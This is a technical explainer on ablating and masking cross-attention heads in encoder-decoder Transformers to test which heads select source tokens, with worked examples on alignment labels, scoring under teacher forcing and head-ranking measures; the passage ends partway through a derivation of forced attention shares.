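# Using ablation to find the attention heads that select source tokens in encoder-decoder Transformers

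## How a decoder reads its source, and why ablation is used to study it

An encoder-decoder Transformer is a neural network that turns one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one, an article into its summary, or a recording into a transcript. The encoder processes the whole input and produces a vector for each piece of it. The decoder writes the output piece by piece, using cross-attention to perform a weighted lookup over all of those vectors. Cross-attention runs in many parallel units called heads, and a natural guess is that some of them determine which parts of the input shape the output. Ablation, which means disabling one component of a trained network and measuring what changes, can test this guess in a way that inspecting a head's attention cannot.

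### Layers, the residual stream and three kinds of attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system, and later models are mostly variations on its layout. Text enters as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of rarer ones. For instance, the German-English system in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) splits the surname Burtone into "bur", "t" and "one". Each token becomes a vector (512 numbers in the original base model), which passes through a stack of layers, six in the encoder and six in the decoder.

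Each sub-layer in a layer computes a result from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector instead of replacing it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. In the original design, a normalization step rescales the total after every addition. Attention sub-layers move information between positions, while feed-forward sub-layers work on each position separately. After the last decoder layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the output and repeats the process.

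Encoder-decoder Transformers use three kinds of attention. In encoder self-attention, every source position draws information from every other source position. Decoder self-attention does the same over the output, except that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Cross-attention connects the decoder to the encoder, and without it the decoder would be a language model with no access to the source. The decoder therefore predicts each word from both the source and the output prefix, and how much each matters varies from word to word. For example, it can predict "gentlemen" after "ladies and" with little help from the source.

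### The attention formula, and why a single head can come out

Take the decoder's vector at output step $t$ and the encoder's final vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one per source token. A head multiplies the decoder's vector by a learned matrix to get a query $q_t$, and multiplies each $x_j$ by two further matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The dot product of query and key scores the match between step $t$ and source position $j$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

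$$\alpha_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad z_t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in the query. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax saturates and training stalls. Vaswani and colleagues write the computation for all steps at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$.

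The base model runs eight heads in every attention sub-layer, each with its own matrices and each producing 64 numbers. In the original notation, the model joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the resulting 512 numbers by one large matrix $W^O$, which makes the heads look entangled. They aren't, at least not yet. The first 64 rows of $W^O$ touch only the first head's output, the next 64 only the second's, and so on, so the product splits into one term per head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, wrote it as a sum and put a switch on each term:

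$$\mathrm{MultiHead}_t = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \, z_t^h W_h^O, \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

When every switch is 1, this is the ordinary model. Setting $\xi_h = 0$ removes head $h$ from the sum and leaves the other heads in that sub-layer unchanged. (Researchers can also replace a head's output with something other than zero.) The effect on the model's output is not a simple subtraction, because the sum enters the residual stream and then passes through normalization and a feed-forward network, both nonlinear, and every later layer receives an altered input.

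### Where encoder-decoder models stand in 2026

Encoder-decoders are now a minority among text models. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) compares systems that turn knowledge graphs into prose, and only two of its model families, T5 and T5Gemma 2, are encoder-decoders. Every other model in it with a published architecture is decoder-only, meaning that a single stack processes the prompt and output as one sequence, without cross-attention.

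Speech recognition offers more models to study. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of speech recognizers, listed 86 models on 27 March 2026, 74 of them open-source. Some reuse the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder recognizer. The listed models use several types of decoder, including Transformer decoders, large language models and CTC, which labels the audio frame by frame. A system with a Whisper encoder therefore may not have cross-attention heads to ablate. For translation, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still describes the encoder-decoder as a common method, but this is weak evidence about what commercial services use.

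*T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) departs from the scheme above by merging the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one module to save parameters. The module has one set of matrices and one softmax over the prefix and the source together. Google DeepMind released the models openly in three sizes, the largest with nominally 4 billion parameters in each half. In a trial on an earlier model, merging cut the parameter count by 6.5% and lowered the average benchmark score from 47.8 to 47.5. Merging also leaves no separate cross-attention head to ablate, since switching off a merged head removes part of the decoder's access to its own prefix as well. Because the softmax is shared, the weights on the source no longer add up to one. The first T5Gemma models kept the standard arrangement, with a separate cross-attention sub-layer in every decoder layer, so head-by-head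 ablation of cross-attention applies directly to them.

### Three things "selecting source tokens" can mean

Saying that a head selects certain source tokens may mean that it puts most of its attention weight on them, that most of the information it passes to the decoder comes from them, or that the decoder would have produced a different output if the head had not read from them. These three properties often occur together, so it is easy to measure one and report another.

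A sentence from *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) shows how they can differ. The source is "und wir wollen dieses Material für alle verfügbar machen". The decoder has produced "and we want to make this material", and the next word is "accessible", which translates "verfügbar". Suppose one Transformer head has the following invented values at this step, with no weight on the other source tokens.

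| Source token | Attention weight | Length of the vector it supplies | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| alle | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| verfügbar | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| end-of-sentence marker | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.065 |

The head selects the end-of-sentence marker if selection is measured by attention weight, but "verfügbar" if it is measured by information, since "verfügbar" supplies about fifteen times as much as the marker. The table does not show whether the decoder depends on this head. A second head may also carry "verfügbar", neighbouring encoder positions may hold some of the word's content because the encoder blends positions, and the prefix "make this material" already narrows the choice. If those sources are enough, the decoder writes "accessible" even without this head.

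A token's attention weight alone does not determine how much it contributes to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that this output is a sum over tokens of a weight times a transformed vector, $\sum_j \alpha_{t,j} f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after it has passed through the head's part of $W^O$. A token with a large weight therefore contributes almost nothing if its transformed vector is very short. They proposed measuring the length of the product, $\|\alpha_{t,j} f(x_j)\|$, and in a German-English Transformer this measure matched source words to target words more accurately than the weights alone. In BERT, an encoder-only model, weight and vector length were negatively correlated on the separator token, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

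Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the same thing in translation cross-attention and offered a reason for it. In their model, the value vector of the end-of-sentence marker had almost zero length in every head they plotted, yet heads put heavy weight on it when the next word followed from the prefix, as with "gentlemen". A head's weights must add up to one, so it cannot set them all to zero. Putting the weight on a token with a near-zero value vector has much the same effect, because little source information enters the residual stream and the prediction depends mainly on the prefix. They retrained the model from five random starting points and found that the choice of token was arbitrary; in one run, heads used the final full stop instead. Anyone ranking heads by raw weight could easily mistake such heads for ones that select punctuation for its content.

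The "verfügbar" sentence is evidence of the gap between information and dependence. Moradi and colleagues forced the attention on "verfügbar" to zero and gave "alle" the most, and the model still produced "accessible". Across their test set, they tried three ways of moving attention off the model's preferred token, changing one output step at a time and leaving the prefix intact. At least one of the three preserved the original word for 68% of function words ("the", "of") but for only 21% of content words. When they set all attention weights to zero, the model still produced the original word for 9% of function words, all of them commas, and for no content words. Content words therefore depend heavily on the source, even though the exact pattern of attention to it sometimes doesn't matter. Their model was an LSTM, an older recurrent design with a single attention mechanism, so the percentages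 should not be applied to a Transformer with dozens of cross-attention heads. More heads provide more routes for the same information, so the gap could well be wider in a Transformer.

A model can also depend on a head that does not select source tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the source still adds a vector to the residual stream, and the later layers were trained with that vector present. Removing the vector may therefore lower quality for reasons unrelated to which tokens the head weights most.

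### Why attention weights did not settle the matter

Papers before 2019 often presented attention weights as an explanation of a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if the weights do explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and substantially different weights should produce a different prediction. Neither held consistently in the recurrent models they tested on classification and question answering. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37, where 1 would be full agreement. For one negative review, they shifted the attention from "waste" to words such as "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01.

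Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased attention weights from trained text classifiers and rescaled the rest. In their main model, on four datasets, neither erasing the most-attended item nor erasing a random one changed the decision for 84% to 90% of test documents. When they kept erasing items until the decision changed, choosing items by gradient often required fewer deletions than choosing them by attention weight. Attention weights were a noisy indicator of importance.

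Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a trained model computes its attention weights, so editing them by hand for one example at a time does not show that any model would behave that way. They instead trained whole models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. This was possible, but the resulting weights were less useful when fixed in a simpler network. On film reviews, they gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.700, against 0.905 for ordinary attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On a news dataset, forcing uniform weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task cannot be used to test whether attention explains predictions. They concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible story or a faithful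 account of the computation.

None of these three papers tested translation, which behaves differently. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, flattened the attention in recurrent models at test time. Text classifiers lost between 0.7 and 8 points of accuracy, while a translation model lost 29.4 of its 31.3 BLEU points (BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, out of 100). When they trained the same design with flat attention from the start, it scored only 10.4 points below the original. Much of the 29.4-point drop therefore seems to come from changing a model after training rather than from a need for selective attention. The split is not exact, because a model trained without selective attention may learn other ways to get information from the source. Even so, the drop in quality from flattening a trained model's attention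 can greatly overstate what selection contributes.

The weight experiments altered a whole attention layer at once, but the translation model that Michel and colleagues studied has 96 cross-attention heads, 16 in each of six decoder layers. Their on-off switch made it practical to test each head. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, survey later work and describe it as a move from visualization to causal testing. Their outline is sound, but several details do not match the papers they cite. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with validating attention through head ablation, but those experiments used a single attention layer with no separate heads to ablate. They also report that Michel and colleagues could remove 70% to 90% of BERT's heads with little loss in performance, but the original figure is about 40%. Finally, they list heads that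 attend to adjacent words among the least important in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), but such heads were among the last removed when that paper's translation model was pruned.

Their complaint that head ablation has concentrated on self-attention is fairer, and it leaves cross-attention with less evidence than its position in the model warrants. The obstacle is that a quality score alone is not enough to tell whether removing a head made the decoder lose the right source tokens. That requires knowing beforehand which tokens the output should have drawn on. Computing time is not the obstacle, since testing 96 heads one by one takes 96 evaluation runs.

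## Labelling the source tokens and shortlisting heads by where they attend

Labels for the source tokens an output should draw on come from outside the model and depend on the task. Translation uses word alignments, speech recognition uses word start and end times, summarization uses the reference summary, and pronoun translation uses the noun the pronoun refers to. These labels are guesses about which tokens the model should have used, not records of which ones it did use, and each kind goes wrong in different ways.

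### What counts as the right source token

A word alignment links each output word to the source words it translates. A common German-English benchmark has 508 sentence pairs with hand-made links, some marked as sure and others as only possible. If $A$ is a proposed alignment, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the sure and possible links together, the alignment error rate (AER) is

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

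usually multiplied by 100, so that lower is better. Where nobody has aligned the text by hand, software has to do it. GIZA++, a statistical aligner, had an AER of 18.8 from German to English in tests by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, so automatic labels contain a fair amount of error before anyone scores a head against them.

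Language models are now used as aligners too. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared two of them, and their lists of the top 15 heads were identical for English and shared 13 heads for Chinese. This agreement suggests that random alignment errors have little effect on the lists, but it doesn't rule out an effect from mistakes both aligners make. A human check of the Chinese-English links found one error that may be of this kind, in which text was linked to the source passage even though it translated nothing there.

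Even a perfect alignment can be the wrong label for selection, because the decoder may have predicted the word from its own prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often more than half of an output word's attention went to the source's final full stop or end-of-sentence marker, which amounts to skipping the source. This happened for 49.1% of adpositions such as "for", 24% of nouns and 6.8% of numbers. A human aligner links "for" to "für" regardless, so a head can be scored as wrong at a step where the model hardly needed the source. Numbers are much better test items because the model seldom skips the source when predicting them.

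Two good translations can also diverge at some step, so that the next word could correspond to either of two source words. The model computes its attention before it has picked one, but a single reference alignment accepts only one and marks the other as an error. *Generating Diverse Translation by Manipulating Multi-Head Attention* (2019) found that the source word each head attends to most is usually a plausible candidate for translation next. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, describe deep cross-attention heads as dividing up the possible word orders between them.

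Chen and colleagues got much better alignments by reading each word's attention one step late, when the word has become the decoder's input. From German to English, this lowered the alignment error rate from 33.3 to 20.9. The third of six decoder layers best aligned the word just written, and the fifth best aligned the upcoming word. Reading attention late helps with word alignment but is misleading for studying selection, because attention computed after the decoder has written a word cannot have influenced the choice of that word. A head that tracks the previous word may still do something useful, but to shortlist heads for selection, we should score them on the upcoming word.

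For speech, the label is a time interval, and a head attends correctly if its weight falls on the audio frames between a word's start and end. In *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025) took word boundaries from phonetic transcriptions for TIMIT, a corpus of read sentences, and from automatic aligners for LibriSpeech (audiobooks) and AMI (meetings). They tested the LibriSpeech aligner on TIMIT, where its F1 score was 91.0 out of 100 with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds and 98.0 with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds. Because the aligner makes some errors, a head could attend to exactly the right frames on LibriSpeech and still lose points. The encoder also mixes information across positions (context mixing), which blurs the intervals further.

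Summaries have no word-by-word counterpart in the source, so researchers usually label a source token as salient if it also occurs in the reference summary, alone or within a longer shared phrase. Cao and Wang's steering experiments, which come later, use these oracle labels. Suppose an article says that a company "laid off 300 employees" and the reference says "the firm cut 300 jobs". Only "300" matches. If the reference had said "company", simple matching would mark every occurrence of that word in the article, though one would be enough. The reference also reflects one editor's choice of facts, so a summarizer that picks other facts worth reporting is judged to have selected badly.

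Pronouns give the narrowest label. In *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation*, Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) collected 12,000 English-German subtitle pairs in which "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es", with 4,000 of each. In "It could get tangled in your hair", the pronoun refers to a bat in the previous sentence, so the salient token is "bat". The German pronoun must be "sie" because "Fledermaus" is feminine. To reduce errors from automatic parsing, they kept a pair only if software had aligned the two pronouns, placed each in a chain of mentions of the same thing, and aligned the nouns they refer to. The "es" cases are weaker because the German tool does not resolve "es", so the noun comes from the English side alone.

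A head that doesn't attend to "bat" may still be working correctly. The decoder can get the gender through self-attention if its prefix includes the previous German sentence, and the encoder may already have copied information about the bat to the position of "it".

### Scoring the output

With the tokens labelled, the experiment needs an outcome score that falls when the decoder loses them. The familiar choices, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summarization, count word sequences that freely generated text shares with a reference. They measure what a user would actually receive, but they make a poor instrument for tracing a single head. A translation model assigns a sentence the probability

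$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

and in free generation every token it picks becomes part of the prefix $y_{<t}$ for all later ones.

Suppose the intact model writes "and we want to make this material accessible to everyone". Ablating one head changes the fourth word from "to" to "everyone", and the model continues from there to produce "and we want everyone to have access to this material". This translation is also fine, but it shares no four-word sequence with the first, and four words is the longest sequence BLEU counts. Because one changed word altered nearly everything after it, the score cannot separate the head's effect at the fourth word from the effects of the different prefix. A change to only the last word would have barely lowered the score. When the first change is a mistake, it can set off what *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes as a cascade of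 errors.

Teacher forcing avoids this by fixing the prefix. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator supplies a prepared answer along with the input and obtains every prediction in a single pass, so no prediction depends on the model's own earlier output. The effect of an ablation at step $t$ is then

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p_{\text{ablated}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

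and one can average it over only those tokens that depend on the source. These need choosing with care, since a fixed prefix gives away part of the answer. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that their model predicted "bur", the first piece of the surname Burtone, almost entirely from the source, but drew on "bur" when predicting "t". The first piece is therefore the one to score. How far the exact position matters in general is less clear. In decoder-only translation models, *Translation Heads* (2026) found similar top heads whether it scored the first output token, the third or a random one, though smaller models did better with later or random positions.

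The prefix can also come from the original model's output instead of a human reference. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023), written for compressed models, generates text with the original model and feeds it to the altered one. It records the first position where their predicted tokens differ and counts all such positions, which gives the number of corrections the altered model would need to reproduce the original output. Both measures apply directly to a model with an ablated head. In the example above, the change from "to" to "everyone" would count once, and the next prediction would start from the original prefix again. Restoring the prefix at every step can hide failures such as skipped clauses or repetition, so some of them appear only in free generation.

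Contrastive pairs are less demanding. Müller and colleagues score the correct German sentence and versions with the wrong pronoun, and count a success only if the correct one is more probable than every alternative. This suits ablation rather well, because damage that makes all German less probable should lower the probabilities of both correct and incorrect versions, and so partly cancel out. However, a model that always preferred "es" would still get a third of the balanced test set right. "Es" is the likely fallback because it accounted for 33.4% of the alignments of "it" in their training data, against 8.4% for "sie" and 5.8% for "er".

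A model that prefers the correct sentence of a pair would not necessarily write it. *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* (2016) notes that the model's most probable translation may contain the error it ranked lower in the pair, or may be correct even when the ranking was wrong. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, show that contrastive tests can produce false positives and recommend building the pairs from machine-generated text, which is closer to what a model processes during decoding.

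The best main measure of whether a head selects source tokens seems to be how much ablating the head changes the probability of source-determined tokens under teacher forcing. Researchers can then use BLEU or ROUGE to check whether the effect matters in practice.

### Ranking heads without touching them

Before ablating anything, researchers often shortlist heads from the intact model's attention weights. As before, $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the weight on source token $j$ at output step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, used three measures:

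$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max_j \alpha_{t,j}$$

$$\text{variance} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \alpha_{t,j}\,(\mu_t - j)^2, \qquad \mu_t = \sum_j j\,\alpha_{t,j}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{t} \alpha_{t,j}\Big)^2$$

Confidence is the average size of the largest weight. Variance measures how far the weight spreads around its average position, with a minus sign so that tightly focused heads rank higher. Coverage adds up the attention each source token receives over the whole output and squares the totals. Yeh and colleagues instead add the lengths of the rows and columns of the attention matrix $A$, whose entries are the $\alpha_{t,j}$:

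$$s(A) = \sum_{t} \lVert A_{t,\cdot} \rVert_2 + \sum_{j} \lVert A_{\cdot,j} \rVert_2$$

A row is long when one step concentrates on few source positions, and the column terms favour heads that don't return to the same position at every step. The remaining measure needs labels. If $G_t$ is the set of source tokens aligned with output token $t$, and $T_G$ the number of steps that have any, the share of steps at which the most-attended token is an aligned one is

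$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{T_G}\sum_{t:\,G_t \neq \emptyset} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j \alpha_{t,j} \in G_t\big]$$

In an invented example, the source is "Danke", "Anna" and a full stop, and the output is "Thanks", "Anna" and a full stop, aligned in order. One head puts 0.8 of its attention on the aligned source token at each step and 0.1 on each of the other two. A second head always puts a third on each token. A third head puts 0.8 on the full stop at every step and 0.1 on each word.

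| Measure | Aligning head | Flat head | Full-stop head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Variance | −1.02 | −2.00 | −1.23 |
| Coverage | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.94 |
| Row-and-column norm | 4.87 | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Most-attended token is aligned | 3 of 3 | tie | 1 of 3 |

The aligning head and the full-stop head both have a confidence of (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.8. Each column of the aligning head and the flat head adds up to 1, so both heads have a coverage of 1² + 1² + 1² = 3. The full-stop head's columns add up to 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4, so its coverage is 0.09 + 0.09 + 5.76 = 5.94.

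So the head that spends most of its attention on punctuation gets the highest coverage score. The column totals always add up to $T$, so the sum of their squares is smallest when every source token receives the same amount and largest, at $T^2$, when every step puts all its attention on the same token. Kim and colleagues interpret the measure as showing whether a head has attended to the whole input, but as written it rises when attention is concentrated on fewer tokens. They did find it more useful than confidence or variance for choosing which cross-attention heads to prune, but that can't be because high-scoring heads attend evenly to the source.

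The other measures also have limitations. Confidence tends to fall as sentences get longer, so heads need to be compared on the same sentences. Variance can make a head look unfocused when the words it attends to are far apart. In "Er ruft seine Mutter heute an" ("he is calling his mother today"), the verb is split between "ruft", the second word, and "an", the sixth. A head that gives each of them half its weight has a variance of 4, while a head that spreads its weight evenly over all six words has a variance of about 2.9.

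Accuracy needs a baseline because a head can score well by position alone when the two languages have similar word order. In their study of grammatical relations in self-attention, Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared each head with a baseline that always attends to the most likely relative position. This baseline is right 38% of the time for English objects, and a head had to be at least 10% more accurate to count. Cross-attention heads should likewise be compared with a baseline that moves along the source in step with the output.

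### Word aligners inside Whisper

Yeh and colleagues applied this kind of ranking to Whisper medium, which has 24 decoder layers with 16 cross-attention heads each, 384 in all. The model first transcribes a recording. The researchers then feed the transcript back by teacher forcing, either in Whisper's own wordpieces or spelled out in characters, and save every head's attention. "She had your dark suit" is five wordpieces but 22 characters, so the character version gives a much finer map of the audio. Dynamic time warping finds the best path through the map that never moves backwards in time, and this path gives the word boundaries. A predicted word end counts as correct if the word is right and the predicted time falls within the tolerance.

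Yeh and colleagues used the true boundaries to pick the best head for each recording, to see whether good aligners existed at all. The 20 heads chosen most often, about 5% of the 384, covered 72% of the TIMIT samples with wordpieces and 95% with characters. They call most of the heads not useful for alignment, but these counts can't establish that by themselves, because a head that is never the best may still be a close second.

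The true boundaries are unknown in practice, so the ten heads with the highest row-and-column norm were selected for each recording and their attention was averaged. The table gives F1 scores with a 50-millisecond tolerance.

| Heads | Output tokens | TIMIT | LibriSpeech | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best head, picked with true boundaries | wordpieces | 76.0 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| Best head, picked with true boundaries | characters | 90.4 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
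| Average of the upper half of the layers | wordpieces | 64.0 | 62.5 | 47.1 |
| Whisper's fixed set | wordpieces | 41.2 | 39.8 | 28.5 |
| Ten heads filtered by norm | characters | 80.7 | 80.6 | 61.9 |

The filtered heads beat Whisper's fixed set by 39.5 points on TIMIT, but part of this gap comes from using characters instead of wordpieces, which alone raises the best head's score by 14.4 points. When characters are used throughout, which makes the comparison fairer, the ten filtered heads score 80.7 on TIMIT and 61.9 on AMI, compared with 42.4 and 28.0 for the average of all 384 heads.

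This method is useful for shortlisting heads, but it doesn't reliably identify the best one. The highest-scoring head was never the best aligner on either TIMIT or AMI, and using it alone gave an F1 of 35.2 on TIMIT. The top ten included the best head for 77.1% of TIMIT recordings. Using 20 heads raised that to 83.2% but lowered F1 to 75.0, because the average then included worse aligners. The column term matters a lot in the invented example but made little difference here, since row norms alone scored 80.5. A different coverage measure from the one above scored 42.2, no better than keeping every head.

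### Why cross-attention is easier to score

All of these measures depend on a cross-attention head's weights adding up to one over the source. In a decoder-only model, the source is only part of the prompt, and its tokens compete for weight with the instructions and the translation so far. Fuxa and Macháček (2026) had to deal with this in *AlignAtt4LLM* when they adapted AlignAtt, a method for translating live speech. AlignAtt stops writing when the attention for the next word falls on source words too recent to rely on. Earlier versions used cross-attention to check this, but Gemma-4 E4B, the model Fuxa and Macháček used, has none.

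They marked where the source began and ended in the prompt and recomputed the attention from the output to that span. In a diagnostic set of 78 examples, on average only 17% of the attention from the model's drafted words went to the source, while 81% went to other parts of the prompt and 2% to the draft itself. The measurement used heads they had already chosen for alignment, so a poor choice of heads does not explain the low share.

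For heads that put little attention on the source, confidence computed on the raw weights would be tiny and would mostly reflect how much attention reached the source. Rescaling the source weights to add up to one can make confidence misleadingly high. A head with 1% of its attention on the source, nine-tenths of it on one word, would have a confidence of 0.9. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) used accuracy, which avoids both problems because it depends only on which source token gets the most attention. With word alignments from GPT-5-mini as labels, they kept the best eight of 336 heads for each language pair. On held-out English-German examples, those eight were right for 90.4% of aligned tokens, compared with 68.5% for all 336 together.

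Without such a selection, decoder-only attention can be almost impossible to interpret. *Salute the Classic* (2024) averaged attention over all 32 layers of a translation model and found that, for a German sentence about going to the park, the English output tokens tended to attend to the same source token, "in". In another model, *Investigating the translation capabilities of Large Language Models trained on parallel data* (2024) found four layers whose attention went entirely to the first token of the prompt. Cross-attention similarly puts idle weight on the end-of-sentence marker, but this is a known source token and easy to exclude. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the weight on the marker and the final full stop, AER fell from 47.7 to 39.3. The merged attention in T5Gemma 2 needs the same care as attention in a decoder-only model.

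### What a shortlist cannot show

A high score means that a head attends in the right places, but not necessarily that the decoder uses what the head passes on. Yeh and colleagues did not test this by removing heads, and they note that a recognizer does not in principle need accurate internal alignments to get the words right. Liu and colleagues removed the heads they had identified in decoder-only models, and translation got sharply worse, while removing random other heads made little difference.

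Choosing heads that agree better with the labels may not improve results much, even when only their attention is used. AlignAtt4LLM uses the selected heads only to decide when to stop writing. In a separate English-German run, using all 336 heads for that decision scored 0.885 on XCOMET-XL, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 0.879 for the best eight, but added about a tenth of a second of delay. The best eight had been about 22 points more accurate on the aligned examples.

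A shortlist can also leave out heads that matter. In the invented example, the flat head ranks last or joint last on every unlabelled measure, but later layers may still rely on its output. The full-stop head ranks first on coverage and ties for first on confidence, but removing it might change very little if its value vector for the full stop is near zero. An ablation experiment should therefore include some low-ranked heads and be run on different sentences from those used for the ranking.

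## Choosing what to change in a head

Switching off a shortlisted head removes everything it supplies, including anything it would still supply if it attended equally to all source tokens. Three other changes leave the head running and alter only where it attends. All three work on a trained model without retraining, but they produce quite different outputs from the same head, so a translation may get worse under one change but not under another.

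A small invented head shows the differences. It reads four source tokens with attention weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Real value vectors have dozens of entries, but here each value is a single number: 5, 1, 0 and 2. The head's output is

$$0.6\cdot 5 + 0.2\cdot 1 + 0.1\cdot 0 + 0.1\cdot 2 = 3.4$$

| Change | Output | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | nothing | everything |
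| Set the output to zero | 0 | all source information from this head | the other heads |
| Uniform attention | 2.0 | the preference for some tokens over others | the average of all four values |
| Mask all but the first two tokens | 4.0 | the third and fourth tokens | the first two, weighted 3 to 1 as before |
| Mask the first token | 1.0 | the first token | the other three, weighted 2 to 1 to 1 as before |
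| Force the first token's share to 0.01 | 1.04 | nearly all of the first token | the other three, plus a trace of the first |
| Force the first token's share to 0.99 | 4.96 | nearly all of the other three | the first token |

### How each change works

Output ablation sets the switch $\xi_h$ from Michel and colleagues to 0. This tests whether the rest of the model works without the head, whatever the head does. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) does this in language models by zeroing the head's slice of the input to the output matrix $W^O$ at every token position. Any bias that the layer adds after $W^O$ stays in place, since it belongs to no single head.

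The output of 3.4 has two parts, and zeroing removes both:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{t,j} v_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_j + \sum_j \left(\alpha_{t,j} - \frac{1}{n}\right) v_j = 2.0 + 1.4$$

The 2.0 is the plain average of the values, which the head would supply even if it weighted all tokens equally. The 1.4 exists only because the weights are uneven. Uniform attention sets every $\alpha_{t,j}$ to $1/n$, which removes the 1.4 and keeps the 2.0, so it tests whether the decoder needs this head to weight some tokens more than others. *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao and Wang, 2021) uses it as the baseline for a head that selects nothing. One way to implement it is to set all of the head's scores to zero before the softmax, as *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci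 and colleagues, 2024) does.

Token masking also acts before the softmax. Cao and Wang add a number $\tilde m_j$ to each score, next to the mask $m_j$ that the model already uses for padding:

$$\tilde\alpha_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + m_j + \tilde m_j\right), \qquad \tilde m_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if token } j \text{ stays visible} \\ -\infty & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

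Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, a hidden token gets no weight, and the softmax divides each remaining weight by the sum of the visible ones. With only the first two tokens visible, their weights rise from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.75 and 0.25. Masking therefore removes the hidden tokens' contribution and also raises that of the visible tokens, here from 3.2 to 4.0. Setting the unwanted weights to zero after the softmax would keep the visible tokens' contribution at 3.2, but the weights would add up to only 0.8, which would shrink the head's output as well as change its content.

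One mask in the table hides everything except the labelled tokens, to test whether the output improves when the head can read only those tokens. Cao and Wang use this mask to steer summaries. The other hides one token, to test whether the decoder relies on this head to read it. Both masks block positions in the encoder's output, and because of context mixing, neighbouring positions may still carry part of a hidden token's content. In a model with merged attention, such as T5Gemma 2, some of the attention weight freed by the mask would also go to the output prefix.

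Mąka and colleagues introduced the fourth change, the forced attention share, to test how heads affect the translation of pronouns. Let $H_j$ be the score of source token $j$ before the softmax, and let $\mathcal{X}$ be a set of $m$ tokens that should together receive a share $C$ of the attention. Every token in the set gets the same new score $\tilde h$, and all other scores stay as they are. If $S = \sum_{k \notin \mathcal{X}} e^{H_k}$ is the total for the tokens outside the set, the share of the set after the softmax is

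$$C = \frac{m\,e^{\tilde h}}{m\,e^{\tilde h} + S}$$

Multiplying out gives $m\,e^{\tilde h}(1 - C) = C\,S$, and solving for the score gives

$$\tilde h = \log\left(\frac{C\,S}{m\,(1 - C)}\right)$$

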